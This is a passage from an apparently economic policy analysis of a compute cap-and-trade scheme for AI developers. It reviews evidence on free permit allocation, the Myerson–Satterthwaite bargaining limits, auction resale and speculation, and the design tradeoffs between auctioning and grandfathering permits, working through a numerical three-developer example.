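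The research centre J-PAL cautions in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States* that the estimate was too imprecise to rule out every effect large enough to matter. The random difference changed when permits arrived but not how many a plant received over the whole programme, and every plant had known its schedule since 1994. The result is therefore good evidence that plants did not time their emissions to match their free permits, but weaker evidence about how a company would respond to a permanently larger share. Total permits also exceeded total emissions until about 1998, and the initial allocation has little chance to matter in a market with a surplus.

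Fowlie and Perloff excluded 27 electricity generators from their main analysis because these could influence the prices of permits and electricity. Those generators may be the most relevant plants for a compute cap. Including them did not change the results, but the test compares plants' emissions with their own allocations and was not designed to measure the effects of market power.

Zaklan (2023), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, studied a much larger change in the European carbon market. Power producers received most of their permits free until 2013, when most producers had to start buying them. Eight countries, mainly poorer ones in central and eastern Europe, could still give producers some free permits in return for modernising their plants. Zaklan compared 304 coal and gas power producers that lost free permits with 81 under the exemption, from 2009 to 2017. He describes earlier evidence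 as extremely scarce and lists only two previous tests, one by Fowlie and Perloff and one by Reguant and Ellerman (2008). Reguant and Ellerman studied Spanish power plants, using a model of short-run electricity production and differences created by Spain's allocation formula.

Across all 385 producers, those that lost free permits cut their emissions by 9.5–14.4% relative to the others. This would count against independence if the two groups were otherwise alike, but they differed in size and other ways. When Zaklan matched producers with similar earlier emissions, his main estimate of the cut shrank to 5.6% and was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error runs from roughly a 19% fall in emissions to a 7% rise, so a sizeable effect remains possible.

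Zaklan divided each group by size and found that the larger three-quarters of producers responded to the loss by acquiring an average of about 800,000 more permits a year each. The theory predicts this response, and the trading data are better evidence for it than the failure to find a change in emissions.

The smallest quarter of producers, by contrast, did not buy significantly more permits, and they cut their emissions by an estimated 19%. Zaklan suggests that trading costs may have put them off buying, or that they were treating their free allocation as a target. He supports the second explanation with Venmans's finding that Belgian industrial companies invested more in cutting emissions when their allocation was below their emissions than when it was above. The small producers accounted for less than 1% of the sector's emissions, so they hardly affect the overall result.

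Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024), in *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, reproduced these figures and then varied the methods. Their checks mostly supported the result for large producers, but only in the sense that they could not reject independence. They also calculated the margin of error by country instead of by company, because each country's government set its own allocation policy. The margin nearly doubled, and they concluded that the estimates were too imprecise to say that independence holds.

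The result for small producers was much less robust. Zaklan had counted producers that lost free permits as small if they emitted less than about 41,000 tonnes a year, but had used a threshold of about 215,000 tonnes for the exempt group. With a threshold of about 55,000 tonnes for both groups, the estimated 19% fall became a statistically insignificant rise of 10%. Moving the original cut-off from the smallest 25% to 20% or 30% also made the result insignificant. This is therefore weak evidence that small power producers find trading difficult, although they may well do so.

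Coiffard and colleagues also found that only about 21% of the producers counted as losing their free permits had lost all of them, since many still received some for producing heat. When they regrouped producers by the permits each received, most of their estimates changed direction, and producers that had lost more free permits emitted more. They could not explain this. Falling trading costs could in theory produce this result, as in the table above, where A starts with fewer permits and ends with more. A simpler explanation is that the new groups differ in other ways, because selling heat is a different kind of business from selling only electricity.

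### From thousands of emitters to a few developers

For AI, this evidence is most reassuring about the plain cost of trading. In the European market, Jaraitė-Kažukauskė and Kažukauskas (2015), whom Baudry and colleagues cite, found that trading costs deterred small companies more than large ones, and companies without their own trading desk were less likely to trade. A developer planning a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars can hire trading staff, and a fixed cost of €10,000 would be trivial next to the price of one permit.

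But large European companies find trading easy partly because so many others take part. Baudry and colleagues counted 5,145 companies in the market. Traders bought an average of 5.6 billion permits a year between 2008 and 2012, about 60% of them on exchanges, where everyone could see the price. A compute market might have fewer than ten serious buyers. With so few, finding a seller would be easy, but there might be no recent price on which to base an offer.

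A small market is also more vulnerable to one holder who won't trade. The European companies that stayed out in a given year held only about 9% of the permits. In the three-developer example, C starts with a third of the permits. If C refused to sell, A would buy 10 permits from B at $50 million each, and the developers would lose three-quarters of the $400 million gain from trading. C might also have a better reason to refuse than habit or paperwork, because selling would help a direct competitor train a better model. A power producer that sells permits on an exchange helps one of thousands of possible buyers.

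## Bargaining over permits when values are private

Resale can also fail when trading costs nothing and both sides want a deal, because each side can misstate a value that only it knows. Suppose C owns a permit that it values at $40 million, and A would pay up to $60 million for it. If C insists on a value of $55 million and A insists that it would pay only $45 million, there is no sale, and the $20 million gain is lost.

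### A limit on every bargaining procedure

Better rules for negotiating can reduce this problem, but usually can't remove it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure can guarantee an efficient outcome under the following conditions:

- One seller owns a single object that can't be divided, and there is one buyer.
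- Each side knows its own value but not the other's, and the two values are independent, so neither side's value is a clue to the other's.
- Each value could be anywhere within a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both sides care only about their average profit, and neither will take part if it expects to lose by doing so.
- No outsider contributes money.

An outcome is efficient if the buyer gets the object whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and the seller keeps it otherwise. The theorem covers haggling, sealed offers and mediation, because each is equivalent to a procedure in which both sides report their values to a coordinator, who then acts for each side as that side would have acted itself. It is therefore enough to study procedures of this kind.

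The obstacle is that giving both sides a reason to report their values honestly costs money. A coordinator could charge A whatever C says the permit is worth, and pay C whatever A says it is worth, so that neither could improve its own price by lying. If the permit is worth $60 million to A and $40 million to C, A would pay $40 million and C would receive $60 million. Each would gain $20 million, but the sale creates only $20 million in total, so an outsider would have to supply the other $20 million. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that some subsidy is unavoidable under their conditions, whatever the scheme.

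### One seller and one buyer

In their standard example, each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If 1 stands for $100 million, the example could describe one developer selling a permit to another.

Let d be the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's. A positive gap of size d has probability density 1 − d, so small gaps are more common than large ones. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain would be the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, or $16.7 million. This average counts as zero the half of cases in which the seller values the permit more. The smallest subsidy that would make the outcome efficient equals this average gain.

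Without a subsidy, the best feasible procedure transfers the permit only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, or $25 million. Integrating from 1/4 instead of 0 gives an average gain of 9/64, or $14.1 million, which is about 84% of the maximum. The procedure misses the 44% of worthwhile sales that have the smallest gains.

A simple form of bargaining achieves this. The seller and buyer each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite Chatterjee and Samuelson's finding that a seller with value v asks for (2/3)v + 1/4, and a buyer with value v offers (2/3)v + 1/12. If one side follows its formula, the other can't do better than to follow its own. C, with a value of $40 million, asks for $51.7 million, while A, with a value of $60 million, offers $48.3 million, so they don't trade. If C valued the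 permit at $20 million, it would ask for $38.3 million, and they would trade at $43.3 million.

Other procedures do worse. If C can name one final price, it asks for $70 million, which best balances a high price against the risk of refusal. On average, this method yields only 75% of the possible gain.

The theorem has exceptions. If every possible buyer's value is above every possible seller's value, a fixed price between the two ranges always produces the efficient sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite also describe a seller whose value is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3, with equal chances. A fixed price of 2 produces a sale exactly when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. It no longer does so if there is even a small chance that the seller's value falls anywhere between 1 and 4 and the buyer's anywhere between 0 and 3.

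In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader however much money the trader has, and find that efficient trade is then sometimes possible. Their result applies better to people than to companies that simply maximise profit, although a developer short of cash may be closer to their case.

### Owners who could either buy or sell

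The theorem assumes that one side starts with everything. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, studied several owners who each start with a share, and found that efficient trade is possible if the initial shares are not too unequal. They assumed that the owners' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, that a share's value is proportional to its size (a 30% share is worth 30% of the whole to its owner), and that everyone has enough money to buy out the others.

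When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the condition for n owners with shares r₁ to rₙ is that the sum of rᵢ^(n/(n−1)) is at most n/(n+1). For two owners this becomes r² + (1 − r)² ≤ 2/3, so each must start with a share between about 21% and 79%.

Shared ownership helps because it gives owners less reason to lie about how much they value the permits. A sole owner can only sell, so it always wants to exaggerate its value. An owner of half might end up selling its half or buying the other half. If it exaggerates, it may get a better price as a seller, but it may also pay too much as a buyer.

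Suppose two developers each own half of a block of permits, and each values the whole block at between $0 and $100 million. Under Cramton and colleagues' procedure, both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder gets the whole block and pays the other the difference between the bids. If values and bids are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is $100 million, the best bid is half the square of one's value. A developer with a value of $60 million bids $18 million, and one with a value of $40 million bids $8 million. The first developer gets the block and pays the second $10 million.

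The permits go to the right developer, but the loser gives up a half-block it values at $20 million for only $10 million. It was willing to take part because it expected to gain about $4.7 million, averaged over all the bids its rival might have made. Both developers therefore have to commit to the procedure before they see the bids. If their initial shares are unequal, the procedure also needs side payments, and the designer has to know how likely different values are in order to set them. Cramton and colleagues found this disappointing, since the owners probably know those likelihoods better than the designer does.

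The initial allocation therefore matters even when trading is free. For three owners, the sum can be at most 3/4. In the grandfathering example, A, B and C start with 90, 20 and 10 permits, which gives a sum of 0.74, just within the limit. A split of 100, 10 and 10 would exceed it, at 0.81. These developers don't really fit the model, because each extra permit is worth less to them than the last, but the figures give some idea of how unequal the shares can be.

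### Why more traders help

When a market has several sellers, a seller that exaggerates its value will often lose the sale to another. Cramton and colleagues cite Gresik and Satterthwaite's calculation that six sellers and six buyers, each trading one unit, achieve 99.31% of the possible gains when values are spread evenly, compared with 84% for one seller and one buyer. If traders can use more than one unit each, two sellers and two buyers are enough for full efficiency in the same example. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several proofs that the problem disappears as the numbers of buyers and sellers become large.

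Even a market of fewer than ten AI developers might therefore work quite well, but only if they all trade in the same place at the same time. The market would be closer to the one-seller, one-buyer case if they negotiated in pairs, or if only one developer had permits to spare.

Companies already buy computing power through private negotiations. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes an AI company's chief operating officer calling Amazon Web Services or CoreWeave to ask for a price. The auction company Auctionomics and the exchange operator OneChronos planned to replace such calls with an exchange where many buyers and sellers would trade at once, using package bids. A permit regulator could similarly bring buyers and sellers together by holding resales on fixed dates.

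### When bidders expect to resell

Resale might fix mistakes made in a government's permit auction, but bidders who expect a resale market will also bid differently in the auction. Winning becomes more attractive because the winner may be able to sell at a profit, and losing matters less because the loser may be able to buy later. Haile (2003), in *Auctions with private uncertainty and resale opportunities*, concluded that bidders' valuations can therefore be higher or lower than they would be without resale.

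Studies of timber auctions support the idea that bidders take resale into account. Haile (2001), in *Auctions with resale markets*, examined US Forest Service sales, where the theory predicts that bidders will pay more if they expect strong competition among later buyers. *Auctions with Resale When Private Values Are Uncertain* uses nearly 3,000 auctions in British Columbia to compare bidders who were likely to have resale opportunities with bidders who were not. The two groups' bids differed in ways consistent with the theory, but they may also have differed for other reasons.

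Resale also attracts speculators. Garratt and Tröger (2006), in *Speculation in Standard Auctions with Resale*, added a bidder that can profit only by reselling the object. In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, the object can then end up with someone other than the bidder who values it most.

Suppose a speculator competes for a permit with one developer, whose value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100 million. The losing bid stays secret, and the winner can make one final resale offer. The formulas in Garratt and Tröger's 2005 version of the article imply that, if neither loses anything by waiting for resale, the developer bids a quarter of its value and the speculator bids a random amount up to $25 million. A speculator that wins with a bid of $20 million can infer that the developer values the permit at less than $80 million.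 It then asks for $40 million, which the developer accepts half the time, so the speculator breaks even on average.

The speculator wins half of these auctions and fails to resell in half of the auctions it wins. The permit therefore goes unused a quarter of the time, which loses about 8% of the value it would otherwise have produced. Without resale, the speculator would have no reason to bid, and the developer would always get the permit. An open ascending auction can have an efficient outcome, but it can also have many inefficient ones in which the speculator profits.

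Hafalir and Krishna (2009), in *Revenue and efficiency effects of resale in first-price auctions*, reached a similar result for two bidders who both want the object, a weak one and a strong one whose value is likely to be higher. Suppose the weak bidder's value is spread evenly from 0 to $100 million, and the strong bidder's from 0 to $200 million. Without resale, a weak bidder with a value of $50 million bids about $26 million and beats a strong bidder whose value is below about $55 million. With resale, it bids $37.5 million and beats a strong bidder whose value is below $100 million. It then offers to resell at $75 million. If the strong bidder's value is between about $55 million and $75 million, it refuses the offer, and the weak bidder keeps a permit that it would have lost without resale.

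Resale instead improves the outcome when the weak bidder's value is above about $86 million. In this example, the gains and losses almost cancel out. Hafalir and Krishna found that, when values are spread evenly, resale reduces efficiency overall if the top of the strong bidder's range is more than about 1.95 times the top of the weak bidder's. As this ratio grows, the loss approaches the 8% in the speculator example, because the weak bidder's own use of the permit matters less and less.

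People may not speculate as much as this theory predicts. Georganas and Kagel (2011) tested it in the laboratory in *Asymmetric auctions with resale*. Weak bidders bid more when resale was possible, but where the theory predicted they would bid above their own values, they did so by much less than predicted.

A ban on resale might not stop companies from transferring permits. *Asymmetric Auctions with Resale* (Hafalir and Krishna, 2008) describes how companies got around British restrictions on reselling mobile telephone licences in 2000. The Canadian company TIW won the most valuable licence with a bid of more than £4 billion, and Hutchison acquired it by buying TIW.

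### The American cellular lotteries

In the 1980s, the US government gave away licences for cellular telephone networks and let the recipients resell them. According to RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses*, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided in 1981 to divide 40 megahertz of radio spectrum between two licences in each local market, one for a telephone company with a wired network and the other for a company without one.

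The FCC traditionally held hearings to decide which applicants would best serve the public. Hazlett notes in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* that the government switched from hearings to lotteries in 1981 and Congress did not authorise auctions until 1993. Cobb, a federal judge, described lotteries in 1986 for licences outside the thirty largest metropolitan areas. By 1991, the FCC had held lotteries for all the remaining metropolitan and rural markets, though it disqualified some of the rural winners.

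These lotteries prompted Cramton and colleagues' work on shared ownership. Before the draw, each of n applicants has a 1/n chance of winning, which is much like owning an equal share of the licence and is a good starting point for efficient bargaining. After the draw, one applicant owns the whole licence, which is the worst starting point. Cramton and colleagues therefore argued that the applicants should agree among themselves who would get the licence before the lottery, instead of relying on the winner to resell it.

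The lotteries also made large networks slow to assemble. A company that wanted to cover several markets had to negotiate with a separate owner in each. The FCC was still issuing licences by lottery until about 1991, so nobody could have completed a national network by buying from the winners before then, although RCR Wireless dates the first commercial systems to 1983.

Most of the well-known delay in cellular service, however, came before the 1986 lotteries, so resale did not cause it. Davis, in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, counts more than a decade between the first proposals and the start of service, and describes legal, regulatory and competitive pressures throughout. Any estimate of what those years cost therefore mainly measures the cost of slow regulation.

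The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) later judged that auctions had assigned licences more quickly, efficiently and cheaply than hearings or lotteries. Kavalar (2014), in *Empirical Studies of the Market for Broadband Personal Communications Service Spectrum*, notes that earlier researchers found little resale immediately after spectrum auctions. This could mean that the auctions gave the licences to the right companies, or that bargaining over resale failed.

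The cellular market offers some support for another part of the standard result, that a free licence has the same opportunity cost as a purchased one. The original owners received their licences free, and FCC staff compared telephone prices with the dates when companies first sold them. Their preliminary analysis suggested that paying for a licence did not lead companies to charge customers more. However, the price data covered only the thirty largest markets, which were not part of the lotteries.

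Delay would do more damage in a market for yearly training permits than in one for cellular licences. A licence is still useful after a year of haggling, but a training permit might have expired by then, unless the rules allowed its owner to bank it.

### Would disclosure help AI developers trade?

A developer's estimate of what its next training run is worth may depend on unpublished experiments, sales forecasts and its customers' plans. It has good reason to keep these from competitors. The assumption that values are independent may also be too optimistic. If A offers a high price for C's permits, C may suspect that A has found a profitable way to use more compute, and decide to keep the permits for a larger run of its own.

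The yearly reports of training compute under a cap would reveal little about what developers would pay for more permits. A regulator could require developers to declare the value of their next run, but they would have the same reasons to misstate it as in a negotiation. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem also covers procedures in which the parties report their values to a coordinator.

A regulator can't solve the problem by publishing all the bids after an auction either. Garratt and Tröger point to earlier work by Krishna showing that bidders who expect this choose bids that conceal some of what they know. Resale would be efficient if everyone's true value became public, but Hafalir and Krishna doubt that an auctioneer could find out those values.

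Disclosure is more promising when an auditor can check it. In the earlier example, where the seller's and buyer's values are spread between 0 and $100 million, an auditor might be able to establish only whether each value is above or below $50 million. If the seller's value were below and the buyer's above, a fixed price of $50 million would always produce a sale. If both were in the same half, they would face the original problem over a range half as wide. Across all cases, the best feasible procedure would capture about 96% of the possible gain, compared with 84% without the auditor.

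This calculation is optimistic, because an auditor can check chip orders, data centre contracts and budgets, but not future profits. Still, it suggests that rough but reliable information could help a lot. The regulator could publish only the broad range for each developer, which would reveal less to competitors than the underlying documents.

If disclosure reveals only one side's value, the result depends on who sets the price. Suppose everyone knows that C values its permit at $40 million, but only A knows what the permit is worth to A. If C makes a final offer, it asks for $70 million, and on average a quarter of the possible gain from trade is lost. If A makes the offer, it can bid just over $40 million whenever the permit is worth more than that to it, and C will accept. The side whose value is private should therefore set the price. But the other side then gets almost none of the gain,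 so developers would resist having to disclose what their permits were worth to them.

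## Auctioning permits or giving them away

An auction can spare developers much of the bargaining that resale requires. In the three-developer example, A, B and C have no need to trade after the auction. Under grandfathering, A has to agree terms with B for 20 permits and with C for 10, and either sale could fail. Even if both sales went through, the choice of method would matter, because the government could use the $4.8 billion that the auction raises, and companies that expect free permits may change their behaviour to get more.

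### An early public price

A developer that plans in January to start a large run in September needs to know what permits will cost. An auction at the start of the year gives everyone a price on the same day. If the government gives the permits away, a price emerges only as holders trade, and outsiders may never learn it if a few developers negotiate in private.

According to Hahn and Stavins, if companies dislike risk and permits are hard to transfer, those with few permits may spend too much on reducing their need for them, in case permits become expensive, and those with many may spend too little. A developer with a small free allocation might have its engineers work on saving compute when buying permits from a rival would have cost less.

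How well an auction reveals a price depends on its rules. *Price Discovery in Emissions Permit Auctions* reports a laboratory experiment in which permits became more valuable to half the bidders without any announcement. Prices followed the change about equally well in sealed-bid auctions where all winners paid the same price and in clock auctions, where the auctioneer calls out prices over several rounds. Prices lagged when winners paid their own bids, especially if bidders could revise their offers until a deadline, because many bidders waited until the last moment.

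In *Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits*, Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues (2009) compared auction formats in which bidders had the chance to collude. Two sealed-bid formats, one with a single price and one where winners paid their own bids, raised more revenue than a clock auction, whether or not bidders could talk to each other. Collusion would be a serious risk with only a few AI developers bidding, so a sealed-bid auction with a single price looks like the best choice for both raising revenue and limiting collusion. A large developer could still bid low on its own to keep the price down.

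A government can also create a public price without keeping the money. In a consignment auction, companies receive permits free, put a share of them up for sale and buy back what they need, and the revenue returns to them. *Emissions Trading with Consignment Auctions* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) compared this arrangement with free issue and an ordinary auction in experiments with hundreds of people who take part in emissions trading. If A consigned its 90 permits at $40 million each, it would receive $3.6 billion, spend $2.4 billion buying back 60, and end up with the same permits and money as under resale. But A could not leave surplus permits unsold out of habit, and B and C would not have to negotiate with it.

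### Laboratory comparisons

Goeree and colleagues (2010) tested the two methods most directly, in *An experimental study of auctions versus grandfathering to assign pollution permits*. They set up laboratory markets with high-emitting and low-emitting companies. The companies bid for permits at auction in one treatment and received them free in the other. In both, they could then trade permits in a spot market, which in theory should have corrected any mistakes in the first allocation.

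Resale did not correct the initial misallocation of permits under grandfathering. High emitters used their market power in the spot market and kept most of the permits. In the auction, low emitters won most of the permits, so companies had less need to trade afterwards. Consumers were better off under the auction, although product prices were only slightly lower.

The experiment also supports one part of the standard result. Companies that received free permits charged their customers for the full market value of those permits, as the opportunity-cost argument implies. They therefore made large windfall profits, which the auction eliminated. Giving AI developers free permits would probably not keep their services cheap.

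Other experiments found less difference between the methods. *An experimental analysis of grandfathering vs dynamic auctioning in the EU ETS* (Botelho, Fernandes and Pinto, 2010) copied features of the European carbon market, including imperfect competition, uncertain emissions and banking. It found that total clean-up costs were similar whether companies bought all their permits at auction or received them all free. Both experiments allowed for market power, so that alone doesn't explain why their results differ.

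*Investment Incentives Under Emission Trading* (Camacho-Cuena, Requate and Waichman, 2012) studied investment as well as trade, comparing a clock auction with two versions of grandfathering. In one version, companies resold permits one at a time in a market where both buyers and sellers named prices. In the other, they resold them through a clock auction. Auctioning and grandfathering performed equally well. The resale method affected how efficiently companies traded permits, but not how efficiently they invested. If that also holds for compute, a regulator that gives permits away should design the resale market as carefully as it would an auction.

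### What the revenue is worth

Income taxes discourage some people from working or investing, and a government can use auction revenue to cut them. Suppose each extra dollar of income tax costs the economy 25 cents in lost work and investment. If the government used the $4.8 billion from its auction to cut income tax, the economy would gain $1.2 billion a year. Hahn and Stavins point to Goulder and Parry (2008) on the choice between auctions and free permits.

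That slightly overstates the advantage of an auction, because free permits increase the profits that the government can tax. With a 25% tax on profits, free permits would bring in $1.2 billion in tax revenue. The auction would raise $3.6 billion more than that, and using the difference to cut income tax would produce a gain of $900 million. This is still more than twice the $400 million that the developers gained by trading from equal shares.

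The government gets this gain only if it cuts taxes that discourage useful activity. Plan A's Citizen's Dividend, paid out of permit fees, would spread the value of the permits widely, but it would not improve people's incentives, because they would receive it whether or not they worked.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) include state-issued permits for compute and robots in their survey of ways to reduce inequality. They expect that once AI can do all essential work, nearly all income will go to the owners of physical capital such as compute and robots. If they are right, giving existing operators free permits would add to the wealth of the people already gaining most.

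### Compensation and lobbying

The case for free permits starts with the cost of a cap to developers. In the three-developer example, suppose the permit values are net of chip and electricity costs. Without a cap, A, B and C would use 100, 80 and 60 units of compute, worth $10 billion to them in total. Under the cap and auction, they keep $2.8 billion of that. Of the $7.2 billion they lose, $2.4 billion is the value of the training they give up and $4.8 billion is what they pay for permits.

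Giving developers the permits would replace two-thirds of their loss if the prices of AI services stayed constant, as the example assumes. But if scarcity allowed them to charge customers more, as companies did in the experiment by Goeree and colleagues, free permits could leave some developers better off than they would be without a cap.

Free permits can also help win votes for a cap, as they did in the bargaining over the American acid rain law. Cramton and Kerr (2002) still prefer auctions, partly because legislators then don't have to decide who deserves permits. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) cites their article, along with evidence of how political those decisions can become. Rode (2021) studied British companies that appealed against their allocations in the European carbon market, and found that those with financial ties to members of the House of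 Commons increased their share of permits on average.

A regulator that asks companies how many permits they need may also get false answers. Requate (2019) reports an experiment in which companies told a regulator how much they would emit without any limit. They exaggerated when permits were free and understated when they had to pay. They almost always told the truth under a procedure designed by Montero, but with more than one company in the industry, that procedure was no more efficient than simply charging for permits. AI developers would have the same reason to exaggerate their training plans if their reports determined how many free permits they received.

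An auction doesn't end lobbying, because companies and voters can still fight over the revenue and exemptions from the cap. But auctions are politically possible. When a group of north-eastern American states began the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market, in 2009, they decided to auction close to 90% of its permits.

Cramton and Kerr also argue that auctions give companies better incentives to innovate. Suppose A invents a training method that uses less compute, other developers copy it, and the permit price falls from $40 million to $36 million. If A was given 90 permits and sells 30, it earns $120 million less. If it buys 60 at auction instead, it pays $240 million less. A therefore has more reason to share the invention under an auction. This matters only for a company large enough to affect the price, which may be why Camacho-Cuena and colleagues found no such advantage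 for auctions in their experiment.

### Newcomers and access to cash

Suppose a fourth developer, D, enters the market with no history of training and the same permit values as B. The cap stays at 120, so the price rises to $50 million, and the efficient allocation gives A 50 permits, B 30, C 10 and D 30. D pays $1.5 billion for its permits, whether it buys them from the government or from other developers.

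Giving permits away once, in proportion to past use, therefore does not raise the price a newcomer pays. But it leaves the newcomer poorer than its rivals, and so less able to survive a failed training run. The newcomer also has to buy permits from the companies it hopes to compete with, and they may refuse to sell, whereas the government can auction permits to anyone.

An auction creates its own cash problems, because winners must pay at once. In the original example, A must find $2.4 billion, B $1.6 billion and C $800 million. The developer that can borrow most easily isn't always the one with the best use for permits. A government could let winners pay in instalments, or only when they surrender their permits, but it would lose money if one of them failed in the meantime.

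*Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management* argues that giving existing users free rights can be more efficient in the long run than auctioning them. Fishers discover fish stocks and help build them up, and they will invest more in this if they expect to keep the benefits. Free rights also lower their cost of capital. This second point applies to AI, since a developer with valuable permits should find it easier to borrow. The argument about investment fits AI less well, because fishers can increase the resource they share, while the value of compute permits comes from the government's cap. A government that wants to slow AI training also has little reason to reward companies for having done a lot of it.

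### Keeping developers from moving abroad

Free permits alone would not prevent what Bornstein and Bedi call "AI leakage", the move of AI companies to countries without a cap. Moving a 10-permit run abroad saves A $400 million if it would have bought the permits, and earns it $400 million if it received them free and can sell them. A therefore has as much reason to move with free permits as with bought ones, unless the rules take permits away from companies that move.

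Governments that want to protect industries from foreign competition therefore tie free permits to output. Hahn and Stavins note that this lowers the cost of producing more. The Waxman–Markey climate bill in the United States would have done this for energy-intensive industries that competed with imports.

The alternative is a charge on imports from places without a cap. According to Hahn and Stavins, this is usually better in theory because customers still pay the full cost of what they buy. However, other countries may be more likely to retaliate. For AI services, the customs authority would also need to know how much compute a foreign developer used to train its model.

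### When using permits earns more permits

Updating means recalculating free allocations based on companies' recent behaviour. Suppose a developer receives s free permits next year for each permit it uses this year. If the price stays at p and the developer values next year's income as highly as this year's, the net cost of using a permit is p − sp, or (1 − s)p.

If only A benefits from updating, and s is 0.6, A's net cost per permit is 0.4p. A uses 100 − 0.4p permits, while B and C use 80 − p and 60 − p. The total, 240 − 2.4p, equals the cap of 120 when p is $50 million. A's net cost is then $20 million per permit, so it uses 80 permits, leaving B with 30 and C with 10. The 20 extra permits are worth $600 million to A, but B and C would have gained $900 million from them. The table compares this outcome with those under no updating and updating for everyone. Values are in millions of dollars.

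| Developers earning 0.6 of a permit for each one used | Permit price | A uses | B uses | C uses | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 7,600 |
| A only | 50 | 80 | 30 | 10 | 7,300 |
| A, B and C | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 7,600 |

When all three developers earn permits at the same rate, the price rises to $100 million, but each still faces a net cost of $40 million. The harm in the second case comes from the unequal terms. A regulator could not correct it by giving B and C a fixed number of extra free permits, because each permit they used would still cost them more than it cost A.

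Equal updating isn't much of a gift to developers once it has been running for a while. They use 120 permits a year, which earns them 72 free ones for the next. If the government auctions the other 48 at $100 million each, it collects $4.8 billion, as much as it would from auctioning all 120 at $40 million each.

Newcomers are worse off, though. If D enters and can earn permits on the same terms as everyone else, the price rises to $125 million. D has no free permits in its first year, so it needs $3.75 billion to buy 30, compared with $1.5 billion without updating. It gets 18 free permits the next year, if it is still in business. If the rules never let D earn permits, it doesn't enter, because its first permit is worth only $80 million to it and the others are paying $100 million. The total value of the permits is then $7.6 billion, compared with a possible $8.2 billion with D in the market.

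### Benchmarks, thresholds and closure rules

Benchmarking can also treat companies unequally. Bornstein and Bedi calculate each company's free permits by multiplying its output, a benchmark and an assistance factor. In their proposal for inference, output is the number of FLOP a company uses, and the benchmark is the electrical power that a FLOP should need. The assistance factor is normally 1, but a regulator might raise it for a company that uses clean energy or is likely to move abroad, and lower it for one that has broken the rules.

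Suppose a company performs 100 units of computing and the benchmark is 0.9 permits per unit. With an assistance factor of 1, it receives 90 permits. If its equipment needs only 0.8 permits per unit, it has 10 left to sell. If another company has the same output but needs 1.1 permits per unit, it has to buy 20. Both companies gain by becoming more efficient, which is what Bornstein and Bedi want.

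But if the regulator uses current output in the formula, the efficient company uses 0.8 permits for another unit of computing and receives 0.9, so it gains 0.1 permits by computing more. The total number of permits also rises with the industry's output, the same fault that Bornstein and Bedi find in credit programmes. To keep the cap fixed, the regulator would have to scale all allocations down, as the ratchet in the American acid rain law did. Even then, different assistance factors would give some companies a larger reward than others for each unit of computing.

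The formula is harder to apply to training. If output and permits are both measured in training FLOP, the benchmark is 1, and companies receive permits for all the training compute they use. A regulator could instead measure output by revenue or number of users, but developers would then have a reason to sell more services to earn permits. Hahn and Stavins explain that subsidising output this way keeps product prices low, so customers have less reason to cut back. Companies must then make larger cuts elsewhere to stay within the cap, and the permit price rises.

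The European carbon market has used several rules that link free permits to companies' behaviour. Bornstein and Bedi (January 2026) write that its allocations follow a two-year rolling average of output, with 15% adjustments. Averaging makes it harder for a company to gain from one unusually busy year, but it also delays the permits that a growing company earns.

Earlier European rules required plants to produce a minimum amount to qualify for their free permits. Branger and colleagues (2015), whom Costello and Grainger cite, found that some plants increased production to reach these thresholds. They calculated that emissions would have fallen further if the number of free permits had risen steadily with output. A similar threshold for AI training could lead a developer slightly short of the minimum to carry out a worthless run at the end of the year.

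The European market also takes free permits away from plants that close and keeps a reserve for new ones. Hahn and Stavins call such rules an extreme but common form of updating. Suppose C receives 10 free permits and has fixed costs of $400 million a year. If it stays open, it uses 20 permits worth $1 billion to it, buys 10 of them for $400 million, pays its fixed costs and makes $200 million. If it closes and can keep its permits, lower demand cuts the price of a permit to $30 million and C sells its 10 for $300 million, so it should close.

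If C loses its permits when it closes, it will stay open to make $200 million. The permits are then worth $7.6 billion to their users, or $7.2 billion after C's fixed costs. A and B would have produced $7.3 billion without C, so the rule wastes $100 million a year. Free permits for new companies can cause the same waste by attracting ones that aren't worth their fixed costs. Costello and Grainger cite simulations by Neuhoff and colleagues (2006), who concluded that a uniform benchmark for old and new plants distorts their decisions least.

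### The rush before the baseline date

Even a single free allocation can change behaviour if companies expect it. Under grandfathering, the regulator has to choose a baseline period for measuring past use. A developer that expects this has a reason to train more during that period to get more permits, even if the training isn't useful.

Suppose A, B and C expect a cap next year and know that each unit of compute they use this year will earn them 0.4 of a permit. At a permit price of $40 million, this reward is worth $16 million per unit. Without it, they would use 100, 80 and 60 units, stopping when another unit was worth nothing after running costs. With it, they continue until another unit loses them $16 million before counting the permits. Each uses 16 more units, and their total use rises by 20%, from 240 to 288.

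The extra training costs each developer $128 million more than it is worth, or $384 million for all three. Their shares of the free permits hardly change, because they all train more, but a developer that held back while the others trained more would get a smaller share. If they thought the cap had only a 50% chance of becoming law, the expected reward would be $8 million, and each would use 8 more units. A baseline that determined free permits for several years could lead to much more extra training.

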